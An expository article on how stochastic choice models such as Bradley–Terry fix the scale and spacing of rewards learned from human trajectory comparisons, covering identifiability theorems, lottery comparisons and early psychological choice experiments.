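# How stochastic choice models fix the scale of rewards learned from trajectory comparisons

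## Trajectory comparisons, returns and noisy choice

Reinforcement learning trains a machine to act by giving it numerical rewards. A designer writes a reward function, which assigns a number to each thing the machine might do, and a training algorithm looks for behaviour that collects as much reward as possible. This works well when success is easy to measure, as in a video game with a score, but badly for a household robot or a chatbot that should be helpful and polite, because nobody knows how to write those qualities as a formula. So researchers often learn the reward function from human judgments. They show someone two examples of behaviour, ask which is better, repeat this with hundreds or thousands of other pairs, and fit a reward function that accounts for the answers.

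A person who prefers one video of a robot to another has not said how much better the preferred one is. The reward function fitted to such preferences still assigns rewards of definite sizes, and those sizes depend on a statistical model of how people make mistakes.

### Rewards and returns

At each step, the agent (the robot or program in training) is in some state (its current situation) and takes an action, which leads to a new state, possibly at random. The reward function R assigns a number to that step. In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) write this number as R(s, a, s′), where s is the state, a is the action and s′ is the next state. Simpler versions leave out the next state. A trajectory is a sequence of states and actions, and a fragment is a finite piece of one.

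The return of a trajectory, G, adds up its rewards, with later rewards counting for less:

G = R₀ + γR₁ + γ²R₂ + …

Here R₀ is the reward at the first step, R₁ the reward at the second, and so on. The discount rate γ is a number between 0 and 1. A policy gives the probability that the agent takes each action in each state. The goal of training is to find the policy with the highest expected return, which is the return averaged over all sources of randomness.

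Suppose a robot carries cups to a table and earns a reward of 2 for each cup it delivers. It has two steps, and γ is 0.5. In trajectory A the robot delivers a cup at both steps, so the return is 2 + 0.5 × 2 = 3. In trajectory B it delivers a cup only at the second step, so the return is 0.5 × 2 = 1. In trajectory C it delivers nothing, so the return is 0.

A rater is the person (or sometimes another AI model) who says which of two trajectories is better. A noiseless rater, who judges by return and never makes a mistake, will always choose A over B, B over C and A over C.

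### How raters compare trajectories

*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) used comparisons to train simulated robots and Atari-playing agents. Contractors read a one- or two-sentence description of the task, then watched pairs of clips, each showing one or two seconds of the agent's behaviour. For each pair, a contractor could pick either clip, call the two equally good, or decline to compare them. Answers took three to five seconds on average, and a task needed several hundred to several thousand of them, which took between half an hour and five hours of human time. The researchers dropped the pairs that contractors declined to compare and counted a tie as half a vote for each clip.

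These clips were fragments, and the two in a pair generally began from different states. The researchers added up the rewards in a clip without discounting, which amounts to assuming that the rater doesn't care when the good part happens within those two seconds.

The set-up is simpler for a language model. The prompt is the state and the whole response is a single action, so a trajectory lasts one step and its return is one reward. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, give an example from PRISM, a dataset of people's feedback on chatbots. Someone asked who the South African president was. One model answered "Jacob Zuma", but the rater preferred another model's response, which named Cyril Ramaphosa and suggested checking a recent source.

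Christiano and colleagues found that, in some domains, people could compare clips more easily than score them, and that the comparisons were just as useful for learning what people want. Decades earlier, the statistician Ralph Bradley gave a similar reason for using comparisons. His *Paired Comparisons* (1982) recommends the method for cases with no natural measuring scale, and especially for judgments of taste or smell, where a person copes better with a few samples at a time.

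### The Bradley–Terry rater

Real raters do slip. They get tired or look away, and the same pair of clips can get different answers on different days. The usual way to allow for this is the Bradley–Terry model, which gives the probability that a rater chooses trajectory 1 over trajectory 2:

P(1 over 2) = σ(β(G₁ − G₂)), where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ)

The logistic function σ turns any number into a probability. It turns 0 into 50%, large positive numbers into nearly 100%, and large negative numbers into nearly 0%. The rationality coefficient β sets how sharply the rater's choices respond to a difference in return.

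When β = 1, a rater comparing B with C, whose return is 1 lower, chooses B 73% of the time. A's return is 2 higher than B's, and the rater chooses A over B 88% of the time. A's return is 3 higher than C's, and the rater chooses A over C 95% of the time. So the rater makes more mistakes when the returns are closer, roughly as one would expect of people.

The pattern is simpler in log-odds. The log-odds of a probability p is log(p/(1 − p)), and under Bradley–Terry it equals β times the difference in return. For the three pairs it is 1, 2 and 3. The log-odds of A over B and of B over C therefore add up to the log-odds of A over C. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) shows that this additivity alone implies the model. The statistician I. J. Good proposed additivity as a requirement in 1955.

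Changing β while the returns stay at 3, 1 and 0 gives quite different raters:

| β | Temperature, T = 1/β | B over C | A over B | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 62% | 73% | 82% |
| 1 | 1 | 73% | 88% | 95% |
| 3 | 1/3 | 95% | 99.8% | 99.99% |
| infinite | 0 | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Many writers use the temperature T, which is 1/β. The term comes from physics, where hotter systems are more disordered; here, a higher temperature means a more random rater. At β = 0 the rater chooses each trajectory with equal probability, so the answers carry no information about returns. As β approaches infinity, the rater always chooses the trajectory with the higher return, though two trajectories with exactly equal returns still get 50% each. Jeon, Milli and Dragan (2020), in *Reward-rational (implicit) choice*, point out that each answer then becomes a hard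 constraint that the chosen trajectory's return must be at least as high as the other's. A single answer of C over B would rule out returns of 1 for B and 0 for C, whereas at β = 1 that answer would only be a bit surprising under those returns.

Jeon and colleagues describe β as a measure of how rational the human is. Rationality here means only choosing in line with a given reward function, so a rater who consistently applied perverse tastes would have a high β relative to a reward function that described those tastes.

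Much of the literature leaves out β, which is the same as setting it to 1, as Kaufmann, Weng and colleagues note in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023). For example, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on training language models, gives the probability as σ of the unscaled difference in reward.

### Where the model came from

The mathematician Ernst Zermelo published the formula in the 1920s as a way to rate chess players. Bradley and his colleague Milton Terry rediscovered it in 1952 as a way to compare foods. In one of their examples, two judges tasted roast pork from pigs on three diets, and each judge compared each pair of diets five times. The first judge picked the first diet in one of its ten comparisons and each of the others in seven of ten, but the second judge liked the first diet best.

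Bradley and Terry gave each item a positive "worth" and set the probability of choosing it equal to its share of the pair's combined worth. For the first judge, the fitted worths were about 0.05, 0.47 and 0.47, so the model predicts that this judge chooses the second diet over the first 90% of the time. In the notation used here, the worth of a trajectory is e raised to the power βG. Doubling every worth leaves the probabilities unchanged, so Bradley and Terry made the worths add up to 1. Multiplying all the worths by a constant corresponds to adding a constant to all the returns, so this convention fixes the zero point of the returns but does not affect the differences between them.

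In 1959 the psychologist R. Duncan Luce reached the same formula from an axiom about choice among any number of options. One consequence of the axiom is that the odds of B against C stay the same whether or not A is also on offer. Boltzmann choice, in which the probability of an option is proportional to e raised to the power βG, satisfies it. Offered all three trajectories at once, a rater with β = 1 picks A 84% of the time, B 11% and C 4%, and B is still about 2.7 times as likely as C. With two options Boltzmann choice is the Bradley–Terry model. (There is a third route to the formula, in which the rater perceives each return with some random error.)

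Christiano and colleagues applied the model to trajectory fragments in 2017, crediting both lines of work. They likened the result to the Elo ratings of chess, where a difference in points predicts how often one player beats another. They also modified the model by assuming that a rater answers completely at random 10% of the time, because people make some mistakes however obvious the answer is. This lowers the probability of A over C from 95% to 91% and caps any probability at 95%, however large the difference in return. So the logistic curve was partly a convenience even for the people who brought it into the field. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, treats the model as a local approximation to a complicated process. This approximation doesn't require human values to be literally scalar or logistic.

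### From answers to a reward function

A modeller learns a reward function by maximum likelihood, choosing the parameter values that make the observed answers most probable. In the cup example, the only parameter might be w, the reward for delivering a cup. The three returns are then 1.5w, 0.5w and 0, and the modeller has to estimate w from the answers.

Suppose raters compare B and C 100 times and choose B 73 times. The standard loss for each answer is −log σ(d), where d is the return of the chosen trajectory minus the return of the other one. If the model gives B and C equal returns, the loss is 0.69 for every answer. Making B's return 1 higher than C's lowers the loss to 0.31 for each of the 73 answers that chose B but raises it to 1.31 for each of the 27 that chose C, and the average falls to 0.58. With a difference of 3, the loss is almost zero for each answer that chose B but 3.05 for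 each that chose C, and the average rises to 0.86. The average loss is lowest when the difference is very close to 1, which makes w about 2.

The upsets limit the difference. If all 100 raters had chosen B, each increase in w would have improved the fit a little, so no finite value would have been best. Hamilton and colleagues state the general condition for finite estimates, which is that however the items are split into two groups, some item in the second group must have beaten some item in the first at least once. Data from a noiseless rater always fail that test here, since C never wins. Some methods that practitioners use to prevent overfitting also limit this growth. Christiano and colleagues penalised large network weights, and Lambert reports that the most common practice is to go through the data only once.

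Real reward functions have many more parameters. Liu and colleagues observe that if the reward is a weighted sum of known features, fitting it is an ordinary logistic regression on the differences between the two options' features. More often the reward function is a neural network. For language models, it's usually a pretrained model with a small extra layer that outputs one score for each response, and the loss is computed from the difference between the two responses' scores.

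Some recent systems learn from comparisons without scoring each trajectory separately. *Robometer* (2026), a reward model for robots, takes both videos as input together and predicts which one is preferred. On unfamiliar data, this raised its measure of trajectory ranking from 0.325 with the Bradley–Terry loss to 0.655.

### What unlimited answers could reveal

More answers make the estimate of that 73% more precise, but no number of answers would remove all uncertainty about the reward. Statisticians call a quantity identified if unlimited data from the assumed model would determine it. Here, a feature of the reward is identified if it is the same in any two reward functions that give the same choice probabilities.

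The overall level of the returns fails this test. Adding 5 to each gives A, B and C returns of 8, 6 and 5, but leaves every difference and every probability unchanged. Skalse and colleagues call a reward function partially identifiable when, as here, even infinite data cannot narrow the candidates to one.

The size of the differences is harder to determine. If every reward is multiplied by ten, the returns become 30, 10 and 0, and a noiseless rater gives the same answers as before. A Bradley–Terry rater with β = 1, however, now chooses B over C 99.995% of the time, up from 73%, so a modeller with enough data could tell the two reward functions apart. The rater's mistakes therefore seem to reveal the size of the differences. But the modeller can infer that size only by assuming β = 1, and nobody has measured the value of β used in the usual formula.

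This matters because the reward function is mainly used to train an agent, as Kaufmann and colleagues point out, and not just to predict more answers. For language models, the training objective usually weighs the learned reward against a penalty for drifting away from a reference policy, so a reward ten times as large counts ten times as much relative to the same penalty. It is therefore useful to know which features of the reward unlimited comparisons could reveal, and which the modeller supplies by assuming a particular form of noise and a particular temperature.

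## What rankings leave free and what choice probabilities add

A noiseless rater ranks trajectory A above B and B above C. Returns of 3, 1 and 0 fit that ranking. Returns of 3, 2.9 and 0 also fit it, although B is then almost as good as A. Returns of 30, 10 and 0 fit it too, and they keep B a third of the way from C to A but make every difference ten times as large as in the first example. A ranking therefore leaves open both the spacing of the returns and their scale. Economists call information about order alone ordinal, and information about the size of differences cardinal.

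The spacing between rewards matters when outcomes depend on chance. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, describe an agent that can play safe for a reward of 0 or take a risk with equal chances of winning and losing, where losing gives a reward of −10. If winning gives 11, the risk averages 0.5 and the agent should take it. If winning gives 9, the risk averages −0.5 and the agent should play safe. A noiseless rater ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so even unlimited comparisons of these outcomes wouldn't show which action is better. The scale of the rewards doesn't affect this decision. If winning gives 110 and losing gives −100, the agent should still take the risk.

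### How adding up steps narrows the spacing

A ranking of three unrelated items allows any spacing between their values. The returns of A, B and C can be more constrained because they are sums of rewards, and the same reward can appear in many trajectories. If every delivered cup earns the same reward w, the returns are 1.5w, 0.5w and 0, so A's return is always three times B's. Returns of 3, 2.9 and 0 would require a reward that depends on timing, with 0.1 for a cup delivered at the first step and 5.8 for one delivered at the second. The ranking still allows w to be any positive number.

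Skalse and colleagues construct a case in which the ranking itself fixes the ratio between two unknown rewards. Their agent is always in the same state and has two actions, one with a reward of 1 and the other with a reward of 1 + γ. Suppose γ is 0.5 and the actions are delivering a small cup, for a reward of 1, and a large cup, for 1.5. Two small cups in a row have a return of 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 1.5, the same as one large cup, so a noiseless rater is indifferent between them. Because of this tie, the reward for a large cup must be 1.5 times the reward for a small one. With rewards of 1 and 1.4, a large cup would still rank above a single small one, but it would no longer tie with two in a row.

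Rewards of 2 and 3 preserve the tie, and so does any other positive multiple. Multiplying every reward by a positive number c multiplies every return by c, so the larger of two returns stays larger. This holds for all trajectories, so noiseless comparisons of returns cannot determine the scale of the rewards.

The tie between one large cup and two small ones depends on their particular reward values, but longer trajectories can constrain any pair of rewards in the same way. In *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards*, Skalse and Abate (2024) consider a noiseless rater who ranks every infinite sequence of states and actions. They prove that if γ is at least 0.5, any two reward functions that produce the same ranking have returns that differ only by a positive multiple and an added constant.

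The proof works by mixing x and y in different proportions. When γ is 0.5, the first step has a weight of 1 and the later steps have a total weight of 0.5 + 0.25 + … = 1. An agent that does x at the first step and y forever after therefore gets a return halfway between those of always doing x and always doing y. Putting x at other steps gives any other proportion, just as a string of binary digits can express any number between 0 and 1. A rater who compares these mixtures with always doing z reveals how far z lies between x and y. Below 0.5, the construction leaves gaps. At γ = 0.4, the first step carries 60% of the total weight, so no sequence gives x exactly half. Skalse and Abate say it's unclear whether the theorem needs the condition on γ, and note that practitioners almost always set γ higher than 0.5.

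A bigger restriction is that the rater has to rank every sequence, including impossible ones, such as a robot being in the kitchen at one step and on the roof at the next. If the rater ranks only possible trajectories, the ranking may not determine the spacing between rewards. Skalse and Abate give the example of a tree-shaped environment, where the agent never returns to an earlier state and earns nothing after reaching the end of a branch. Chatbots are an extreme case because the whole response is a single action. If three responses have rewards of 3, 1 and 0, changing the rewards to 3, 2.9 and 0 would leave the ranking the same, because no trajectory adds two of these rewards together.

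### Two theorems about noiseless rankings

Skalse and colleagues ask which changes to a reward function would leave a given kind of data exactly as it was. Their Theorem 3.10 concerns a noiseless rater who ranks all possible fragments, whatever their length and wherever they begin. The answer depends on the environment, so the theorem gives bounds:

- In every environment, positive linear scaling leaves the ranking unchanged.
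- In no environment does the ranking survive a change that reorders the rewards of possible steps, or that makes a zero reward non-zero or the reverse.

Rewards for impossible steps are always free, because they never enter any return. The second bound follows from the shortest fragments. Ranking one-step fragments against each other reveals the order of the rewards. The theorem also allows an empty fragment, whose return is 0 because it has no steps. Ranking a one-step fragment against it shows whether that step's reward is positive, negative or zero. Skalse and colleagues use the term "zero-preserving monotonic transformations" for reward changes that preserve both the order and the signs.

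Each bound is exact in some environment. In the example with small and large cups, the ranking leaves only the scale of the rewards free. For the looser bound, Skalse and colleagues use an environment in which only one step earns a reward. This is a slightly odd example, because changing one positive number to another is just a rescaling. The chatbot with three responses is clearer. The middle reward could change from 1 to 2.9 without affecting the ranking, but not to 4 or −1.

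Theorem 3.11 concerns full trajectories that begin in one of the environment's starting states. Ranking these leaves an additional freedom, called potential shaping, which assigns a number Φ(s) to each state and adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to the reward for moving from s to s′. After discounting, the amount added on entering a state cancels the amount subtracted on leaving it. In the cup example, suppose Φ is 2 for the state halfway through the task and 0 at the start and the end. The first reward then rises by 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the second falls by 2. The rewards along trajectory A change from 2 and 2 to 3 and 0, but its return is still 3, since the second reward counts for half. The returns of B and C also stay the same, at 1 and 0.

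Shaping changes the return of a full trajectory by −Φ at its starting state, because that is the only state whose potential isn't cancelled by an earlier step. If Φ is −5 at the start, all three returns rise by 5, to 8, 6 and 5. In general, if Φ has the same value k at every starting state, every full return changes by −k and the ranking stays the same.

Theorem 3.11 shows that the ranking of full trajectories is unchanged by this kind of shaping, by positive linear scaling, and by changes to the rewards of unreachable steps. This is only a lower bound on the ambiguity, since Skalse and colleagues note that other changes also preserve the ranking in some environments. They leave open what the full set of such changes is. Skalse and Abate's later theorem answers that question for a rater who ranks every conceivable sequence.

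### Comparing lotteries

A rater who never makes mistakes can still reveal the spacing by comparing gambles. Suppose A's return is 3, C's is 0 and B's is unknown. A fair coin flip between A and C has an expected return of 1.5. A rater who goes by expected return will choose the coin flip if B's return is below 1.5 and B if it is above. The rater's choice distinguishes returns of 3, 1 and 0 from returns of 3, 2.9 and 0, which direct comparisons of A, B and C cannot do.

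Varying the lottery's odds locates B's return more precisely between those of A and C. If A, B and C have returns of 3, 1 and 0, the rater is indifferent between B and a lottery that gives A one third of the time and C otherwise. The same is true if the returns are 30, 10 and 0. Choices between lotteries therefore determine the relative spacing of the returns but not their scale.

In Theorem 3.12, Skalse and colleagues apply John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern's theory of expected utility, published in the 1940s, to trajectories. Preferences between all lotteries over full trajectories determine the reward function up to positive linear scaling, potential shaping where Φ has the same value at every starting state, and changes to the rewards of unreachable steps. Unlike Theorem 3.11, this theorem characterises the remaining ambiguity exactly.

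A ranking of lotteries over trajectories is enough for choosing between policies, because following a policy in an uncertain environment amounts to entering such a lottery. Two reward functions that rank all lotteries the same way therefore agree about which of any two policies has the higher expected return. In Knox and colleagues' example, it would be enough to ask whether a coin flip between winning and losing is better than playing safe.

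### From choice probabilities to returns

Bradley–Terry raters reveal spacing without any lotteries, because they make mistakes more often when the returns are close. If β is known, they reveal the scale as well. Let p be the probability that the rater chooses trajectory 1 over trajectory 2. The model gives

p = 1/(1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

and therefore

1 − p = e^(−β(G₁ − G₂))/(1 + e^(−β(G₁ − G₂)))

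Dividing the first expression by the second leaves p/(1 − p) = e^(β(G₁ − G₂)). Taking the logarithm of both sides and dividing by β gives

G₁ − G₂ = (1/β) × log(p/(1 − p))

So the difference in return is the log-odds divided by β. Here is the calculation for the three trajectories when β = 1:

| Comparison | Probability | Odds | Log-odds | Difference in return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 88.1% | 7.39 | 2 | 2 |
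| B over C | 73.1% | 2.72 | 1 | 1 |
| A over C | 95.3% | 20.1 | 3 | 3 |

If the modeller sets C's return to 0, B's must be 1 and A's must be 3. Adding a constant to all three returns wouldn't change the probabilities, but the probabilities do rule out returns of 30, 10 and 0, which would give log-odds of 20, 10 and 30. A rater with β = 0.5 would make more mistakes, and the log-odds for the true returns would be 1, 0.5 and 1.5. A modeller who knew that β was 0.5 would divide these log-odds by 0.5 and get the same differences of 2, 1 and 3.

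Two of the three comparisons are enough to recover the returns. The third is a check, because the log-odds of A over B and of B over C must add up to the log-odds of A over C. Here 2 + 1 = 3. *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* (2026) states the general rule that some set of returns fits the probabilities exactly if and only if the log-odds around every loop of comparisons sum to zero, and that the returns are then unique up to a constant. In the loop from A to B to C and back to A, the log-odds are 2, 1 and −3, which sum to zero. If raters chose A over C only 90% of the time, the log-odds for that pair would be 2.2 instead of 3, the loop would sum to 0.8, and no returns could reproduce all three probabilities.

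Passing the check is weaker evidence than it may seem. As *Attention-Limited Reward Learning* points out, a consistent taste for concise answers or familiar formats also produces log-odds that add up, even when it leads raters to pick answers they would reject on reflection. The check also can't test the value of β, because log-odds that add up still add up after they are all divided by the same factor.

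Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), in *Is RLHF More Difficult than Standard RL?*, turn the derivation into an algorithm. Raters compare each new trajectory many times with one fixed reference trajectory. The algorithm then estimates the difference in return from the share of comparisons the new trajectory wins, by inverting the link function, which maps differences in return to choice probabilities. To save human effort, it requests comparisons only when reward functions that fit the earlier answers give different returns for the new trajectory. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm can then train on the estimated returns as if they came from the environment. The method needs a link function that is known and never too flat. Wang and colleagues prove that with a noiseless rater, whose link function is flat except for a jump at zero, the data may not determine the best policy.

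Voting theory shows the same contrast. A voting rule normally uses only which option each person prefers, not how strongly, so it can choose an option that is much worse on average than the best one. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) observes that if a person with fixed utilities compared each pair many times, following the Bradley–Terry model, the answers would reveal those utilities up to a constant and avoid this problem. It adds that answers pooled from people who disagree are not obviously as useful.

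### Full trajectories and empty fragments

Theorem 3.9 of Skalse and colleagues covers Bradley–Terry raters with a known β who compare full trajectories from the starting states. Comparing each trajectory with one reference trajectory gives every return relative to the reference's return, which remains unknown. The choice probabilities therefore determine the reward function except for potential shaping with the same Φ at every starting state and the rewards of unreachable steps. Unlike rankings, they also fix the scale of the rewards. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) conclude in *When Your AIs Deceive You* that such comparisons determine the optimal policy, because that policy depends only on the returns and adding a constant to all of them doesn't change it.

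Theorem 3.8 is about fragments, and here even the constant disappears. A one-step fragment has a return equal to the reward for that step, and an empty fragment has a return of 0. If p is the probability that the rater chooses the single step over the empty fragment, then

R(s, a, s′) = (1/β) × log(p/(1 − p))

If a rater with β = 1 chooses delivering a cup over the empty fragment 88% of the time, the rater must assign the cup a reward of 2. Adding 5 to every reward would raise the cup's reward to 7 but leave the empty fragment at 0, because it has no steps, and the rater would then choose the cup 99.9% of the time. One-step fragments also reveal potential shaping. In the earlier example, shaping changed the reward for a cup from 2 at both steps to 3 at the first and 0 at the second, so the rater would choose the first cup over the empty fragment 95% of the time and the second only 50%. The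 probabilities therefore determine the reward of every possible step exactly.

| What the rater compares | Type of rater | What stays free |
|---|---|---|
| Fragments | Noiseless | Scale, and in some environments the spacing (Theorem 3.10) |
| Full trajectories | Noiseless | At least scale and shaping (Theorem 3.11) |
| Lotteries over full trajectories | Noiseless | Scale and shaping (Theorem 3.12) |
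| Full trajectories | Bradley–Terry, known β | Shaping (Theorem 3.9) |
| Fragments | Bradley–Terry, known β | Nothing (Theorem 3.8) |

"Shaping" in this table means shaping that shifts all full returns equally, and rewards for steps that never happen are free in every row.

Theorem 3.8 gets its strength from comparisons with an empty clip. Raters can't watch a clip with no steps, so they would have to judge whether a step is better or worse than nothing at all. Researchers usually show pairs of clips of equal length instead. Adding a constant to every reward then raises both totals by the same amount, so no probability changes, as Knox and colleagues explain. In their example, an agent gets −1 for every step until it reaches a goal, so it should hurry. Adding 2 to each reward makes every step worth +1, and the agent then does best by never reaching the goal, yet raters who compare equal-length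 clips would give the same answers. Knox and colleagues report that this problem arose dramatically in their own experiments. Comparing clips of different lengths would reveal the constant, because it adds twice as much to the total of a two-step clip as to that of a one-step clip.

### Why mistakes can carry information

A rater who makes mistakes can reveal more than one who doesn't, but only over many repetitions of the same comparison. One answer from a noiseless rater shows whether B is better than C, whereas a Bradley–Terry rater with β = 1 gets it wrong 27% of the time. When the comparison is repeated, the noiseless rater keeps giving the same answer, while the noisy rater's error rate converges to a number that depends on how far apart B and C are.

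Skalse and colleagues make this precise by asking which kind of data can be computed from the other. The choice probabilities determine the ranking, since the better trajectory is the one the rater chooses more than half the time, but the ranking doesn't determine the probabilities. The noisy data therefore contain strictly more information than the noiseless data.

A rater's mistakes reveal how far apart the returns are only if the probability of a mistake depends on the returns. A rater who answers at random 20% of the time and perfectly otherwise chooses A over B, B over C and A over C 90% of the time each, and would do the same if the returns of A, B and C were 3, 2.9 and 0. Even unlimited answers from this rater would reveal only the ranking.

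The same effect appears in *1-Bit Matrix Completion* (Davenport, Plan and colleagues, 2012), which studies how to recover a table of numbers, such as how much each user likes each film, from answers that record only a thumbs up or a thumbs down. If each answer shows exactly whether the underlying number is above or below zero, very different tables can produce the same answers, so the table cannot be recovered even when every user has rated every film and the overall scale is known. If random noise with a known distribution shifts each number before the user answers, the table can be estimated, provided that its structure is simple enough. Under some conditions the estimates are as accurate as if users had reported the numbers themselves.

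Davenport and colleagues compare this to dithering, the engineering trick of adding noise to a signal before rounding it. A kitchen scale with a single light that comes on above 100 grams stays dark for both a 90-gram apple and a 20-gram strawberry, however often someone weighs them. But if the cook adds a random extra weight each time, the apple will turn on the light more often than the strawberry. A cook who knows how the extra weights vary can work out both weights in grams from how often the light comes on. Similarly, a known β in the Bradley–Terry model specifies how much noise the choices contain, so the choice probabilities fix the scale of the rewards.

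The change from noisy to noiseless choice is less abrupt in practice than in the theorems. With unlimited data, the scale can be recovered for any finite β above zero, but not for infinite β. But a rater with β = 20 would choose C over B only about once in 485 million comparisons, so no real experiment could distinguish this rater from a perfect one.

*Human irrationality* (2021) similarly concludes that people's systematic biases, as well as their random slips, can convey extra information about what they want if the learner models them correctly. It also warns that wrongly assuming people are rational can lead to worse inferences than ignoring their behaviour altogether.

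### What the theorems take for granted

The theorems assume that the modeller knows each choice probability exactly, which would take an unlimited number of answers about every pair. Small errors matter most when the rater nearly always picks the same option. Going from 98% to 99% changes the log-odds by 0.7, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%. In Wang and colleagues' guarantee, the number of questions grows with the inverse square of the link function's smallest slope, so halving that slope quadruples the number.

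Skalse and colleagues note that real datasets can be quite small. If a dataset contains only one comparison of each pair, there is no choice frequency to convert into a difference in reward. Fitting a reward function can partly make up for this by pooling answers across pairs. In the cup example, w can be estimated without anyone seeing the same two trajectories twice. But pooling is only as reliable as the assumptions that connect one pair to another.

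A deeper objection is that choice frequencies may reflect how easy it is to see which response is better rather than how much better it is. Raters might prefer a response with a corrected spelling mistake nearly 100% of the time, and do the same for a response with a corrected medical danger, even though the second correction matters far more. This doesn't affect the mathematics of Theorems 3.8 and 3.9, but it challenges the assumption that real mistakes depend on differences in value in the way the model requires. Researchers can also ask people for cardinal judgments directly. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) reports that such feedback led to models with higher preference ratings and higher scores on preference-based benchmarks.

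Skalse and colleagues stress that their results depend very heavily on the exact form of the noise, and that many other kinds of noise wouldn't reveal cardinal information. They add that real data are unlikely to follow the assumed process perfectly. Lang and colleagues call Boltzmann choice false in practice, though they use it as an optimistic simplification. Wang and colleagues prove that the best policy can be undetermined when the link function is unknown, even if there are only two candidates for it.

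The theorems also take β as given. Both recovery formulas divide by it, and the choice probabilities don't determine its value. A modeller who knows only that β is positive can infer from log-odds of 2, 1 and 3 that B lies a third of the way from C to A, but a perfect rater could have revealed this too by comparing lotteries.

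## Where the unit of reward comes from

The Bradley–Terry model assumes that the further one return exceeds another, the more often the rater chooses the better trajectory. It also assumes that the choice probability follows a specific curve, the logistic function with a known β. The first assumption can determine the spacing of the returns if there are enough suitable trajectories to compare, but the unit comes entirely from the second.

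For example, a rater with β = 1 chooses A over B 88% of the time and B over C 73% of the time. The first assumption implies that the reward gap between A and B is larger than the gap between B and C. Converting the percentages into gaps of 2 and 1 requires the logistic curve.

### Spacing from the order of probabilities

Davidson and Marschak (1958), in *Experimental Tests of a Stochastic Decision Theory*, worked out what follows from the first assumption alone. They write P(a, b) for the probability that a person chooses option a over option b. They call u a utility function if, for any four options,

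P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d) exactly when u(a) − u(b) ≥ u(c) − u(d)

Utility is the economist's term for how good an option is for someone. Here, the utility of a trajectory is its return. The definition uses only the order of the probabilities, so it doesn't specify how much the difference in utility grows when the probability rises from 73% to 88%.

Some sets of probabilities don't allow any such function. Rearranging the inequality on the right gives u(a) − u(c) ≥ u(b) − u(d), so the probabilities must satisfy what Davidson and Marschak call the quadruple condition:

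if P(a, b) ≥ P(c, d), then P(a, c) ≥ P(b, d)

Suppose that in another trajectory, D, the robot delivers a cup only at the first step, for a return of 2. A differs from D only by an extra cup at the second step, and B differs from C in the same way. A Bradley–Terry rater with β = 1 therefore chooses A over D 73% of the time, and B over C at the same rate. The quadruple condition then requires the rater to choose A over B exactly as often as D over C, and the rater does choose each 88% of the time. If the rater chose D over C only 80% of the time and the other rates stayed the same, no returns would fit the definition, whatever the shape of the curve.

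Even when a utility function exists, a small set of options may not determine the spacing between utilities. Suppose the modeller has only A, B and C and sets A's utility to 1 and C's to 0. The rater chooses A over B more often than B over C, so B's utility must be below 0.5. Any value between 0 and 0.5 satisfies the definition, so returns of 3, 0.1 and 0 fit as well as 3, 1 and 0. Including D determines the spacing. The rater chooses A over D, D over B and B over C at the same rate, 73%, so the three gaps must be equal and B's utility must be 1/3.

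To guarantee a unique spacing, Davidson and Marschak assume that the set of options is rich enough to meet three conditions:

- Any two options a and b have a midpoint c, for which P(a, c) = P(c, b).
- If P(c, d) > P(a, b) > 1/2, there is an option g that is worse than c but still better than d, with P(g, d) at least as large as P(a, b).
- A finite number of equal steps can bridge any gap, however close to 50% the choice probability for each step has to be.

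They also assume that no probability is exactly 0 or 1. A utility function then exists if and only if the quadruple condition holds, and it is unique up to a positive linear transformation (multiplying every utility by the same positive number and adding the same constant). Debreu (1958), in *Stochastic Choice and Cardinal Utility*, reached a similar result with different richness conditions. One of them requires that if a person chooses *b* over *a* 40% of the time and *c* over *a* 80% of the time, then for any percentage in between, there is an option the person chooses over *a* exactly that often. Ryan (2019), in *Stochastic Expected Utility for Binary Choice*, calls this solvability and uses it to ensure that the link function has no jumps.

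A modeller can use midpoints to find the spacing of returns without knowing the curve. If the rater chooses A over some trajectory M as often as M over C, M's return must be halfway between those of A and C, which is 1.5 if they are 3 and 0. A second midpoint, between M and C, has a return of 0.75. The rater usually chooses B over the second midpoint but M over B, so B lies between a quarter and a half of the way from C to A. Further halving narrows this range towards one third. The modeller only needs to know which probabilities are equal and which are above 50%. But the same trajectories would be midpoints if the returns were 30, 10 and 0, so halving cannot reveal the scale.

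### Testing the idea with wagers

Davidson and Marschak tested the theory on 17 students from a logic class at Stanford. Each student chose between two wagers 319 times over three sessions. Each wager had two equally likely outcomes, both wins or losses of at most 56 cents. To settle a wager, the student rolled a die with one nonsense syllable, such as ZOJ, on three faces and another, such as ZEJ, on the other three. About a third of the choices led to a roll for real money, and the students didn't know in advance which ones.

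Repeating the same question to measure a choice probability failed in a pilot study. Students nearly always gave the same answer, apparently because they remembered it, which would have made almost every estimated probability 0 or 1. Davidson and Marschak therefore never showed a student the same pair twice in the main experiment, so they couldn't estimate any single probability or test the quadruple condition directly.

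They instead tested one of its consequences, strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses a over b at least half the time, and b over c at least half the time, they must choose a over c at least as often as they make either of those choices. People who satisfy this condition should seldom answer in cycles, choosing a over b, b over c and c over a.

Each student answered 76 sets of three questions that tested strong transitivity for wagers, and another 76 that tested it for differences in utility. Random answers would have produced an average of 19 cycles per 76 sets. Strong transitivity would have produced about 10.5 if every combination of probabilities it allows were equally likely. The students averaged 7.9 for wagers and 8.1 for utility differences. By Davidson and Marschak's statistical rule, 15 of the 17 students satisfied strong transitivity in each test.

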